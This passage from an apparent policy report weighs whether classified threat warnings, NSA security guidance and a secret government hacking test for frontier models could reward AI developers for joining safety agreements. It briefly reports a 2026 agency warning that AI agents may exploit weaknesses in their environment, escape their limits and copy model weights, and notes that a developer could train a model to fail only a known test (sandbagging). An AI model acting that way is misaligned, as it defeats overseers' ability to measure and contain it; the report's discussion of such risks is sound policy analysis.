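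A year later the service had barely grown. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014) counted 40 participating organizations, from only three of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Two carriers were providing the service, and DHS had added no others since taking charge. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to become providers or to use the data on their own networks, but most did not yet have the required security, and vetting one company could take eight months.

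The auditors also examined the data DHS was sending the carriers, which came to 50 to 60 indicators three times a week. One carrier told them that some indicators were redundant, that the format varied, and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. This was one company's opinion, but the company sold the service and so had little reason to criticize it. DHS could not have settled the question, because its analysts checked the indicators by hand and had no way to tell which were unique to the program.

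DHS agreed with all three of the auditors' recommendations and told them that a new system for managing indicators had been ready since May 2014. The auditors closed the related recommendation after seeing that DHS had approved the system for classified data. They did not test whether the indicators had improved.

HSToday reported that DHS later opened the service to all public and private organizations based in the United States. CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021) described it as the only commercial security service that used sensitive and classified threat information, and named three companies that sold it. An American AI developer could have bought it regardless of its safety practices. CISA has since labeled its *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)* page "Archived Content", but the label does not show whether the service has ended.

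Many organizations still wanted more classified information. GAO (2023), the audit office that works for Congress, examined the obstacles to sharing threat information. Thirteen federal agencies and other organizations named limited sharing of classified or sensitive material, ten named late sharing, and nine named information they couldn't act on. The pilot's evaluators had found in 2012 that getting classified data does not solve the problem of late data.

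### The NSA's free services for defense contractors

Defense contractors can now get help from the NSA without paying a carrier. The agency's free services are open to any company that has a Defense Department contract or access to the department's non-public information. One service checks every website name that a company's computers look up and blocks the malicious ones. Another scans the company's internet-facing machines for weaknesses, and a third runs automated practice attacks inside its network. The NSA also has a threat intelligence service, the closest of these to a members' briefing, through which it gives contractors non-public information about threats to their industry and answers their questions.

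NSA (2024) reported in its annual cybersecurity review that 1,000 companies had enrolled in these services by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. The agency puts the defense industry at more than 100,000 companies, so about 1 percent had signed up. The services are free, so price cannot be the reason, but many small suppliers may not know about the offer or may not want the NSA near their networks.

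One figure in the review seems to contradict the 2011 pilot. The program blocked more than 3.4 million threats among a little over twenty suppliers of the US military's European Command, and 3.2 million of those blocks, or 94 percent, came directly from NSA indicators, compared with 4 percent in the pilot. However, the NSA was counting blocks, and one infected computer that tries to reach its operator every minute produces more than half a million blocks a year. Six such computers could account for nearly all of the 3.2 million. The website filter also uses commercial threat feeds alongside the NSA's own knowledge, according to DC3's *DIB Support and Resources*, a page from the Pentagon's cyber crime center. The total therefore does not show how many blocks a commercial filter would have made on its own.

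The agency's individual cases are better evidence. In one, it found that several companies carrying cargo for the military were running software with known flaws and that hackers were trying to exploit them. It alerted the companies, which patched their systems within hours and confirmed that nobody had broken in. Only the hackers' interest in those companies was secret. The flaws were already public, and a diligent company could have fixed them without the warning.

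The NSA's eligibility rule is awkward for a safety agreement because it doesn't take safety commitments into account. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Under the rule, each company would qualify for free services for as long as it held such a contract, but a small laboratory with no government work would not qualify, however careful it was.

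### How little the threat feeds overlap

Research on commercial and open threat feeds is more encouraging about what one more source can add. A feed is a regularly updated list of indicators that a company can load into its security systems. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn, Pearce and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight feeds of malicious files' fingerprints, and found that most entries in a typical feed appeared in no other feed. It also compared lists of addresses that scan the internet for weak machines with traffic reaching a large block of unused addresses, where any visitor is suspicious. Even combined, the lists contained only a small share of the scanners seen there.

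*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen, Egbers and colleagues, 2020) compared the feeds of two leading commercial vendors, which most researchers can't afford. It found almost no overlap between the two, or between either one and four large open feeds. Even for 22 hacking groups that both vendors claimed to track, the overlap averaged only 2.5 to 4 percent. When the same indicator appeared in both vendors' feeds, it reached one about a month later than the other, on average.

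If two expensive vendors following the same hackers see mostly different things, an agency that intercepts those hackers' messages probably sees things that both vendors miss. This is a serious argument against dismissing classified signatures because of the 2011 result. It also makes the carrier's complaint in the 2014 audit surprising, unless DHS was relying heavily on the same open sources as everyone else.

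The two sets of findings are compatible, though, because Li and Bouwman compared lists while the Carnegie Mellon researchers counted detections. Suppose a contractor and the NSA each hold 1,000 signatures and have only 40 in common. If the hackers attacking the contractor use only files that match those 40, the NSA's other 960 signatures add nothing. This is quite likely if the contractor built its list from earlier attacks on its own network. Low overlap therefore means that a new source will add entries, but those entries may not match an attack on a particular company.

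Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence. These customers cared less about coverage than the researchers had expected. They wanted carefully selected information that saved their analysts time, because skilled analysts were scarcer than data. A smaller, well-chosen government feed could suit them if someone checked it for duplicates before sending it.

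### AI developers compared with defense contractors

The largest AI developers in 2026 resemble the strongest contractors in the pilot. They have large security teams and can afford several commercial feeds, and Google owns Mandiant, one of the best-known companies that investigate break-ins. The 2011 result suggests that classified signatures would add little to what these developers already detect. The gain might be even smaller now, because some state hackers leave fewer malicious files for signatures to match. NSA (2024) described how the Chinese group Volt Typhoon blended in with normal activity on its victims' networks by "living off the land," which means using software that is already there.

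Distillation is even less like what the pilot tested. Carriers could filter malicious files out of the contractors' email because the files have recognizable contents, but a distiller's question to Claude may look the same as a student's.

Other differences favor secret warnings. After a decade of thefts, the contractors already knew a good deal about the hackers targeting them. AI developers are newer targets, and the specialists RAND interviewed said that most of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. The pilot also did not test warnings that a particular intelligence service is preparing to bribe an engineer or tamper with a shipment of servers, which a company's own filters would not produce. The NSA's alerts to cargo companies reached someone who could act within hours, so warnings that a person sends directly need not involve the delays of 2011.

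Smaller laboratories are more like the contractors that gained most from the pilot. A start-up with a capable model and two security staff might benefit a great deal from a filter that uses NSA signatures, and its staff would not need clearances if an internet carrier did the filtering. But much of that benefit would come from having any good filter, which the laboratory could buy from a commercial provider.

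The 2011 figure is therefore a fair guide to what signatures would add for OpenAI or Google. It is less useful for judging the value of rarer warnings about spies, because nobody has run a comparable trial of those. The count of 52 cases came from about three months of filtering at 17 companies. A similar trial with AI developers would need to record, for each secret warning, whether the company already knew, how long before any public notice it arrived, and what the company did with it. In 2014, DHS could not say whether companies already knew about its own indicators.

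## Plans for AI security material that is part public and part classified

In the cases so far, officials decided what to publish one document at a time, usually after an investigation or a trial. Congress and the White House have also tried to decide this in advance. Two bills from 2025 would have the NSA write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft, with general advice for companies and an optional classified annex. In August 2026 the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing how well AI models can hack and kept the standards secret.

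### The House and Senate bills

U.S. Congress' *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) would have the NSA's AI Security Center write an "AI Security Playbook" for defending the most dangerous AI models against foreign governments and other well-funded thieves. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced the House bill, H.R. 3919, on June 11, 2025. The NSA's director would decide which models are dangerous enough to be covered. The bill's definition of theft extends to misuse of public interfaces, which seems broad enough to include distillation.

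The playbook would identify weak points in AI data centers and at leading developers, and the components and research insights most useful to a thief. It would also explain how to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. In the last part, the NSA would have to say whether any level of security requires heavy government involvement, which RAND had expected for its highest level. The agency would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI inside a secure government facility.

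The House bill would put the playbook's general guidelines and best practices in an unclassified portion that the NSA can share with companies. "Detailed methodologies and intelligence assessments" could go in a classified annex. The NSA would also send Congress a final report on the playbook within 270 days. The report would have an unclassified version for "relevant individuals," a separate version for the public, and an optional classified annex.

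The bill doesn't explain why it requires a public version, but the likely reason is that officials could otherwise send an unclassified report to only five large companies. A public version would also reach a small laboratory unknown to the NSA, and outside specialists could check it for mistakes. However, the requirement applies only to the report on the playbook, not to the playbook itself.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 3202, on November 19, 2025. Kelly said it would get the NSA "prepared to spot attacks early," according to FedScoop's *Lawmakers seek NSA playbook on AI security under bipartisan bill*. Their version leaves out the questions about government involvement and adds sabotage and the AI supply chain, which includes training data and computing equipment.

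U.S. Congress' *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) also divides public from classified material differently. The House bill provides only general advice in unclassified form, while the Senate bill requires "detailed best practices, principles, and guidelines" and allows a classified annex. The Senate bill also requires classified material for briefing "service providers," which it does not define but which probably include cloud companies. These briefings are the closest thing in either bill to a members' benefit, but providers would not have to make any safety commitment to receive them.

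### What Congress enacted

Neither bill passed on its own, but Congress put a shorter provision on the same subject in the annual defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. The House's intelligence bill for that year had included a section titled "AI security playbook," according to the text on the U.S. Congress website. The final provision is section 6601 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2025), and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists it among the act's AI provisions.

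| | H.R. 3919 | S. 3202 | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | theft | theft and sabotage | theft and sabotage |
| Unclassified content | general guidelines and best practices | detailed best practices | for the NSA's director to decide |
| Classified content | optional annex | optional annex, plus required briefing material | for the NSA's director to decide |
| Reports to Congress | after 90 and 270 days | after 180 and 365 days | none |
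| Public version | of the final report | of the final report | none |

AGORA's text of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) requires the NSA's director to "publish" the guidance but does not guarantee that the public will see it. The director is to share it with agencies, researchers and companies "as determined appropriate," at unclassified or classified levels. A classified document for three companies would apparently satisfy the law, as would a free download. Congress therefore dropped the advance division between public and classified material that both bills contained.

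The final wording also leaves more room for a membership reward than the bills did. The director could decide that only developers in a safety agreement are appropriate recipients, which the section neither forbids nor encourages. But the section covers guidance on weaknesses and defenses, which is usually less urgent than a warning of an ongoing attack.

Almost a year later, the NSA does not appear to have identified any public document as the guidance that section 6601 requires, though it may have circulated a classified version. It has kept publishing general advice, including "Best Practices for Cyber Hygiene," which recommends network inventories, multifactor authentication and prompt patching, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Issues Cyber Hygiene Guidance for AI-Enhanced Threats* (2026).

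NSA (2026) announced another document in October, written with CISA and the Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST. By then NSA's center was using the name Super Intelligence Security Center, because Trump had ordered agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their communications, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The October document lists ten practices for companies that train or test AI agents. One is to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their surroundings, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

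The October document deals mainly with AI agents that break out of their limits without instructions to do so, while Section 6601 covers foreign governments that steal or sabotage AI. The subjects overlap in places, since the agencies warned that an agent might copy model weights, but the document would not meet the law's requirement even if the NSA had written it for that purpose.

### Dividing one warning between the public part and the annex

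An invented example shows what the division would mean for a developer. Most servers in a data center contain a management controller, a small computer that lets technicians restart or repair the machine from a distance. Suppose the NSA discovers that one model of controller will accept altered software, and that a foreign intelligence service is exploiting this. The example is plausible, since CISA added a real flaw in such controllers to its catalog of exploited flaws in June 2025. Under the House bill, the NSA would probably sort its sentences like this:

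| Sentence | Where it would go |
|---|---|
| An intruder who controls a management controller may be able to copy model weights from the server. | public part |
| Keep these controllers on a separate network and reject software that the manufacturer has not signed. | public part |
| One model accepts unsigned software when it restarts after a power cut. | annex, until the manufacturer releases a fix |
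| A foreign intelligence service has practiced this attack since March. | annex |
| The service has altered controllers that a particular distributor sells to AI data centers. | annex |
| A source inside the service photographed the altered parts. | neither |

The sentence about power cuts is the hardest to place. It describes a method of attack, so the House bill would let the NSA put it in the annex. The Senate bill would push the NSA to publish the corresponding advice in detail, but specific instructions about restarts after power cuts would point attackers to the flaw. Under either bill, the NSA would probably wait for the fix, and the sentence would then belong in an ordinary public notice.

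The sentence about the source would not appear even in the annex, because cleared engineers at a private company do not need it to protect their servers. The annex is also written for outsiders, so the NSA would keep some of what it knows out of it.

A developer that read only the public part could still protect itself, but with more work. If it had 20,000 servers and needed two hours to check each controller, the checks would take 40,000 hours, or about a year for twenty technicians. If it also knew the distributor's name from the classified annex, it might find that only 600 of its servers had suspect parts. Checking those would take 1,200 hours, or five weeks for six technicians. The annex is therefore very useful to a developer with limited staff, but it would not stay secret for long if every company that read it stopped buying from that distributor.

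Under section 6601, the NSA's director could publish the first two sentences and give the next three to chosen companies, or put all five in one classified document. If all five were classified, outside developers would not even get the advice to reject unsigned software unless they found it in older public guidance, where similar advice is common.

### The White House's secret test

Trump's June 2, 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up the classified hacking test and the voluntary framework. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."

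The White House met the August 1 deadline but did not reveal what the framework contains. The order classifies the test but not the framework, which observers had expected to see, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told the outlet that just because something is unclassified "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." The two bills' requirement for a public version would have prevented this practice in the NSA's case.

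There is a stronger case for keeping the test itself secret. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* notes that detailed hacking tests could give criminals a guide to improving their own systems. A developer that knew the questions could also train its model to fail only those while keeping its other hacking abilities. Neither argument applies to the framework's rules on confidentiality or on who may see a model early.

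### Who met with officials

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google helped shape rules that their competitors could not read by commenting on a draft before the deadline. They asked the government not to interfere with A/B testing, in which a developer compares two versions of a model by giving them to different users, and the White House agreed, Campus Technology wrote, citing Politico.

On August 4, White House staff went over the finished framework with a larger group. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and unnamed smaller companies as participants, and Campus Technology added Google. But a source in Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) said that only a handful of companies had been in the room. Either way, most of the industry was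 absent, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that companies without an invitation "remain in the dark."

Some of those companies may stay out because they know too little about what they would be joining, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Like Arrow's buyer, they cannot inspect the information before they commit, and they cannot read the terms of the agreement either. A government that wanted developers to join a safety agreement in exchange for warnings would have to publish the conditions, even if it kept the warnings secret.

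### What developers give and what they are told

Participating developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before trusted partners, the organizations that receive it early to strengthen their defenses. The order provides for confidentiality and intellectual property protection but leaves the details to the unpublished framework.

Earlier testing agreements suggest what "access" means in practice. NIST (2026) said in May that developers frequently gave its testing center, CAISI, models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that some tests could take place in classified environments. Officials expected the new framework to mirror reviews already under way, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. A model without safeguards is especially useful to a thief, and taking part could give spies one more place to steal it from.

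In return, a developer can ask whether a model under development meets the secret threshold, and can help choose the trusted partners. Agencies may also share their assessments of the model, in as much detail as they choose, but the order does not require them to share information about foreign spies or hackers.

If a government tester used an AI model to find the flaw in the management controller from the earlier example, the result would count toward the model's hacking score. The developer might learn that its model had crossed the threshold, but not that a foreign service was already using the flaw against data centers like its own. The flaw would probably go to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, which would arrange a patch for everybody.

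### Events since August

The White House had not published the framework by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that month that the company had submitted its Astra model for review, and he called the process "productive." Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results or say who took part, so Altman's remark is some of the best public evidence that anyone is using the framework.

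The public may also be getting less information about the government's other tests. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cited a June Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order.

Five Democratic senators, including Kelly, wrote to the administration on August 3 asking for a public framework and an unclassified answer to their questions within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Kelly and Young had proposed the same form for the NSA. In September the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted the same.

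Semafor's *View*, an opinion column, expressed less concern. It argued that the government has little to hide yet because private companies know much more about AI safety than it does. By this account, the framework mainly gives officials an early look at new models. If that is right, information flows mostly from developers to the government, and a developer gains little except goodwill by joining.

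On September 29 the White House turned to a different arrangement, a one-page voluntary accord that six companies signed in public. It calls for internal controls, an external auditor and board oversight. Officials met the signatories on December 3 and set deadlines, including December 31 for hiring the auditor, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House also announced that the participants had repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Because the announcement was public, the signatories gained no exclusive knowledge of the assessment's conclusion.

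### What a secret test is worth to a developer

Officials can reserve a secret test for members more easily than a secret warning. A security company can find the same hackers as the NSA and publish their network addresses, but it cannot discover a test's threshold if that exists only in a government document. Officials also face less pressure to reveal the threshold, because keeping it secret does not leave a hospital or water utility open to attack.

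Developers that take part in the framework can learn something about the threshold even if nobody tells them where it is, while competitors outside it have to guess. Suppose a company runs its own hacking test on three models, which score 40, 55 and 70, and submits them all. If officials designate only the strongest as covered, the company knows that the threshold lies between 55 and 70 on its own scale, as long as the official test measures similar skills. It can then plan an extra month before releasing a stronger model.

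The competitor may not care, however, because it can legally release its model without any government review. The threshold matters to it mainly if it fears that officials will intervene anyway. Forlini reported that in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company to improve security before their release. After that, a developer might join the framework to avoid a similar intervention rather than to get useful information.

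*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework also exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. Threat warnings would also be a weak incentive for many of these developers, because a company that gives its weights away doesn't need warnings about attempts to steal them. It may still want to protect its training code and unreleased models.

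## What stays exclusive, and whether it can reward membership

A secret test threshold is one thing a government could reserve for members of a safety agreement. The five cases show what else officials have withheld, and for how long.

| Case | What everyone got | How late | What officials kept back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 guidance on deploying AI systems | general practice, methods in outline | no particular attack, so no delay to measure | unknown, perhaps the reasons for some of the advice |
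| Advisories on state-backed hackers | methods, addresses, some signatures | at least ten months after private notices about Salt Typhoon, and up to eight years after the first evidence about QTFY | victims' names, intelligence sources |
| 2026 advisory on distillation | six company names, methods, signs of suspicious accounts | seven months after Anthropic's own account, and at most 138 days after any private briefing under NSTM-4 | evidence of how the companies used the answers and of what Beijing knew |
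| 2011 pilot for defense contractors | nothing | never published | every signature, and the full evaluation |
| Plans for part-classified material | the laws and orders themselves, general advice | no publication date | the testing framework, the hacking test and its threshold |

In this table, more secret information is not generally more useful. Officials kept every signature in the pilot secret, but of 52 cases, the signatures caught only two that the contractors would have missed. In the distillation case, developers would have benefited from more detail, but much of the information had come from them.

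A government could still offer members five kinds of information that outsiders would not get immediately: early notice, warnings meant for one company, the evidence behind an accusation, answers to a developer's own questions, and secret test standards.

### Lead time

Early notice is the easiest benefit to promise, because officials only have to tell members first. Its value depends on what the attackers do before the public advisory. If hackers break into twelve developers at a rate of one a month, a private warning after the first break-in could protect the other eleven, while a public advisory ten months later could protect only one. If they attack all twelve in the same week, neither warning prevents a break-in, but the private one can help members remove the intruders sooner.

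Outsiders often get some notice too. Emeksiz, Khatiwala and colleagues (2026), in *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense*, examined 54 attacks on hospitals, power companies and other essential services between 2010 and 2024. They searched for public signals with a verifiable link to each attack, such as a shared software flaw or hacking group. They linked public alerts from US-CERT, the US government's cyber alert service, to 15 of the attacks, and reports from leading security companies to 42. Excluding signals that came after the attack, the median alert appeared 32 days before it and the median company report 24 days before. A private warning is therefore useful only for what it adds to public notice, which may already come a month ahead.

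Companies can also gain time by watching more sources. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects technical traces of attacks from social media. Of the 1,126 entries that appeared in both its results and six public feeds, the system found 18.7 percent, about 210, before the feeds did. This helps most against criminals whose phishing sites and malware many people notice and discuss. A server that a spy uses once, against one laboratory, will probably not be mentioned on social media.

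### Warnings to one company

A warning that hackers have reached a company's servers is worth more to that company than any public advisory. The warning loses its value within days or weeks, once the intruders have taken what they wanted. If it comes from an intercepted message, no security vendor can sell a substitute.

Officials would probably give such a warning to an outsider anyway, so it is a poor reward for membership. The Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic suggests that it is hard to cut off a leading developer. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from all military work after a dispute over its terms of use, but other parts of the government, including the NSA, kept working with the company, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The NSA, which is part of Hegseth's own department, presumably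 wanted access to Anthropic's models, and that interest gives it good reason to warn the company about spies.

The FBI also investigates crimes against companies regardless of their safety commitments. Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race* reported that the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee in the autumn of 2026 on charges of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, cited the case on television while warning that companies must guard against commercial and state-sponsored espionage. He did not say that a foreign state was behind the alleged crime.

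The largest developers are hiring people with intelligence experience. According to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), which is based largely on a Financial Times report, OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and a former NSA director sits on its board. Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff for risks. In its IPO filing, it told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so.

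These recruits can't bring their old agencies' current files, but they know how a foreign intelligence service approaches an engineer with debts or relatives abroad, and that knowledge goes out of date slowly. A small laboratory can't afford many such people, so it would gain more if an official called with a warning.

### The evidence behind an accusation

Agencies usually publish an accusation without the intercepted messages or informants' reports that support it. Engineers have little use for this evidence, but executives might use it to decide how much to spend on security.

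*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), includes a related complaint from one industry expert. The expert said the government shares too much technical data that soon goes out of date and that firms can often get themselves, and too few assessments that could guide executives. The researchers suggested briefings on whether, and how heavily, foreign states are targeting frontier models.

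Suppose a company is deciding whether to move its weights into isolated storage, which would slow its researchers down. Proof that a foreign service has assigned a team to steal them could settle the question. The proof would also stay relevant for a year or more, because a state's priorities change more slowly than the servers its hackers use. But a company that already assumes China wants its weights would make the same decision without it. The evidence is therefore valuable only to companies that don't already expect to be targeted, and public accusations have reduced their number.

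### Answers to a developer's own questions

A developer may want to know whether a supplier's equipment is safe, or whether a job candidate has ties to a foreign intelligence service. Each answer takes analysts' time, so an agency can easily reserve answers for members. An answer about a supplier stays useful longer than one about an attack in progress.

Mitch and colleagues recommended government red teams, which attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Some of these teams use classified intelligence to imitate Chinese or Russian hackers. The company learns which of its defenses failed without seeing the intelligence, so engineers without clearances can fix them.

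Government tests can also last longer than commercial ones. The RAND researchers found that commercial tests typically take two to three months, while CISA's team once spent eight months testing a single federal agency. Agencies already test defense contractors and critical infrastructure companies for free.

Outsiders can buy an ordinary red team, and Google and Microsoft have their own, but testing based on secret intelligence is hard to replace. Some of the government's findings still become public. In October 2023 the NSA and CISA published an advisory on ten common configuration mistakes, based on their teams' tests of large organizations. Any developer could read the list for free but would not learn from it which of the ten mistakes its own engineers had made.

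The difficulty is a shortage of testers. Military red teams struggle to hire and keep staff, and CISA's red teams lost people in early 2025. A government that promised every member an eight-month test might have to take testers away from a navy or a power grid.

### Secret test standards

The classified hacking test gives developers no information about who wants to steal from them, but knowing its threshold could help them plan a release. That knowledge will probably go out of date quickly. In *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony to a House subcommittee, Frontier Model Forum director Meserole (2026) said that many public hacking tests are close to saturation, the point at which so many models score so highly that the results no longer show progress. Officials who run a secret test will face the same problem and will have to replace its questions or move its threshold.

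Outsiders can run public tests, but they can't find out what threshold officials have set, and some may not want to ask. Juan Londoño, an analyst at the Cato Institute, warned that the government's role in choosing who gets early access to models could be used against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The White House has done little to reassure such companies. When it finished the framework, it would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*.

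### What joining adds

A developer can work out what it would gain by joining with a subtraction:

gain from joining = value of public and secret information together − value of public information alone

Officials who advertise a members' briefing would naturally count every attack it helps to stop. Subtracting the attacks that a free advisory would have stopped anyway leaves those that were stopped only because of the briefing.

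One way to value information is to multiply the number of intrusion attempts in a year by the share that the developer catches because it has the information, and then by the cost of a theft. All the numbers in the next table are invented. The calculation assumes that every attempt the developer misses ends in a theft, which makes all the savings too high.

| Invented example | Ordinary criminals | Top state service, good warnings | Top state service, weak warnings |
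|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion attempts a year | 200 | 2 | 2 |
| Share caught with public information | 98 percent | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| Extra share caught with secret data | 0.5 percent | 15 percent | 1 percent |
| Cost of one theft | $2 million | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Value of public information alone | $392 million | $400 million | $400 million |
| Value of public and secret information | $394 million | $700 million | $420 million |
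| **Gain from joining** | **$2 million** | **$300 million** | **$20 million** |

With public information alone, the developer misses only four attempts a year by ordinary criminals, and the secret data catches one of them. Against a top state service, public information misses most attempts and each one does far more damage, so even a small improvement can be worth a lot. The gain depends on the share of attempts that only the secret data catches, which can't exceed the share that public information misses.

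Suppose joining also costs $50 million a year in delayed releases and staff time, another invented figure. The developer should then join only in the middle case. It breaks even if secret data helps catch an extra 2.5 percent of the state service's attempts, because 2.5 percent of two attempts at $1 billion each is $50 million. That means preventing one more theft every twenty years. No company could tell from experience whether its warnings were that good, and the 2011 pilot's count is too small to settle the question.

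The cost of a theft may be the most doubtful number. A country might lose $1 billion when a rival copies a leading model, but the developer might lose much less, because a foreign intelligence service doesn't compete for its customers. If the developer's own loss is $100 million, the gain in the middle case falls from $300 million to $30 million, and joining no longer pays. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power and health care, whose founders believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate safeguards. A reward based on reducing the developer's own losses has the same weakness as market forces, because it leaves out the losses to everyone else.

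Like public advisories, private warnings that officials would give to an outsider don't count toward the gain from membership, since the developer gets them without joining. If there is an 80 percent chance that officials would pass on any warning that mattered, the gain in the middle case falls from $300 million to $60 million. If, in addition, the developer's own loss is only $100 million, the gain is $6 million.

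### The argument that advisories leave too little

A skeptic could argue that secret warnings will not persuade a developer to join if it would otherwise stay out. On this view, agencies publish most of what defenders can use, what they keep back adds little protection, outsiders can get the important part of it in other ways, and joining has drawbacks.

The best support for the claim that most useful information is public seems to come from Emeksiz and colleagues, who found that two kinds of public source together had a linked signal for 92.6 percent of the 54 attacks they studied. But they included only attacks that had a public signal by the day they happened, and they also counted signals that appeared during the response to an attack. The figure therefore shows how few public sources a defender needs to watch, but doesn't measure how often attacks come without public warning.

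All 54 attacks also did confirmed harm to the victim's operations, whereas a spy who copies model weights wants those operations to keep running. The skeptic's claim is plausible for attacks that shut down a hospital or a pipeline, but the study provides no test of it for sophisticated state attacks, most of which stay secret, according to RAND's specialists.

The claim that exclusive intelligence adds little protection is strongest for indicators. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) cites a study in which defenders relied on an average of 7.7 threat intelligence providers, and warns that the volume of indicators produces more false alarms than security teams can handle. A government feed would often be the eighth or ninth source for analysts who are already overloaded. They would also struggle to judge its quality. *Software Updates Strategies* (2022) reports from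 earlier research that companies use threat data in their decisions but lack measures of its quality.

Free government alerts already give outsiders a decent filter against false alarms. Emeksiz and colleagues also examined twelve cases, mostly serious software flaws, in which no attack became publicly known within 180 days. US-CERT alerts were linked to none of them, while the government's general database of flaws was linked to eleven. With only twelve cases, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 22 percent.

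The skeptic's claim is weaker for red-team tests and for warnings to a single company, because neither adds to the already large number of indicators. A test that shows an engineer how someone could copy a model's weights gives her one thing to fix.

Whether outsiders can get the important part elsewhere depends on who they are. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole named as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, have signed a voluntary agreement to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Meserole also said that many leading developers have their own voluntary channels to the government. Some already work in classified settings. Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* that the two companies gave separate classified briefings on their hacking-capable models to staff of the House Homeland Security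 Committee in April 2026. Secret warnings would add one more channel to the several that these companies have. A start-up with two security staff has only commercial feeds and public advisories, so secret warnings would make a more noticeable difference to it.

Some developers would also give up more than others by joining. One that already lets government testers examine its models would give up little by signing an agreement that requires it, but it would probably sign without a reward. The reward matters only for developers that are close to undecided, and there may not be many. A company that publishes its weights has little to steal, and a defense contractor already qualifies for the NSA's free services. That leaves mainly mid-sized developers with closed models worth stealing and no Pentagon contract.

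The skeptic is therefore right about indicators and general advice, and probably about the largest companies. The argument fails for smaller developers with closed models if officials offer tests and answers that they really would refuse to outsiders.

### The few attacks that cost the most

An average across all attacks hides the ones that matter most, as the two state-service columns show. A developer could catch 98 percent of intrusions with free advisories and still lose its most valuable model to one of the other 2 percent. The leading developers may be exposed to this risk. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The fourth level is meant to stop the standard operations of leading state hackers. Reuters could not verify the report, according to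 Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

If the report is right, it supports a low estimate of the share of state attacks that the two companies would catch on their own. But it also limits how much a warning can help, because a company without isolated storage might learn that a foreign service plans to attack and still lose its weights days later. For such a company, isolated storage could be a better use of $50 million than membership.

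Another answer to the objection is that security vendors and cloud companies with clearances can act on secret warnings for customers who never joined anything. An industry expert told Mitch and colleagues that Google and Microsoft already take part in classified intelligence sharing. Both companies rent computers to AI developers. If the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw in the software that keeps its cloud customers apart, Microsoft would repair it for all of them, including those that had not signed a safety agreement, and the NSA would want it to.

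But a cloud company doesn't interview the developer's job candidates or decide which engineers may copy the weights, and it may not see mistakes in the developer's own code. A top state intelligence service that found the cloud well defended would probably turn to the developer's staff. Outsiders therefore have a harder time getting warnings about people from a vendor than warnings about machines.

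### Advisories that make readers want more

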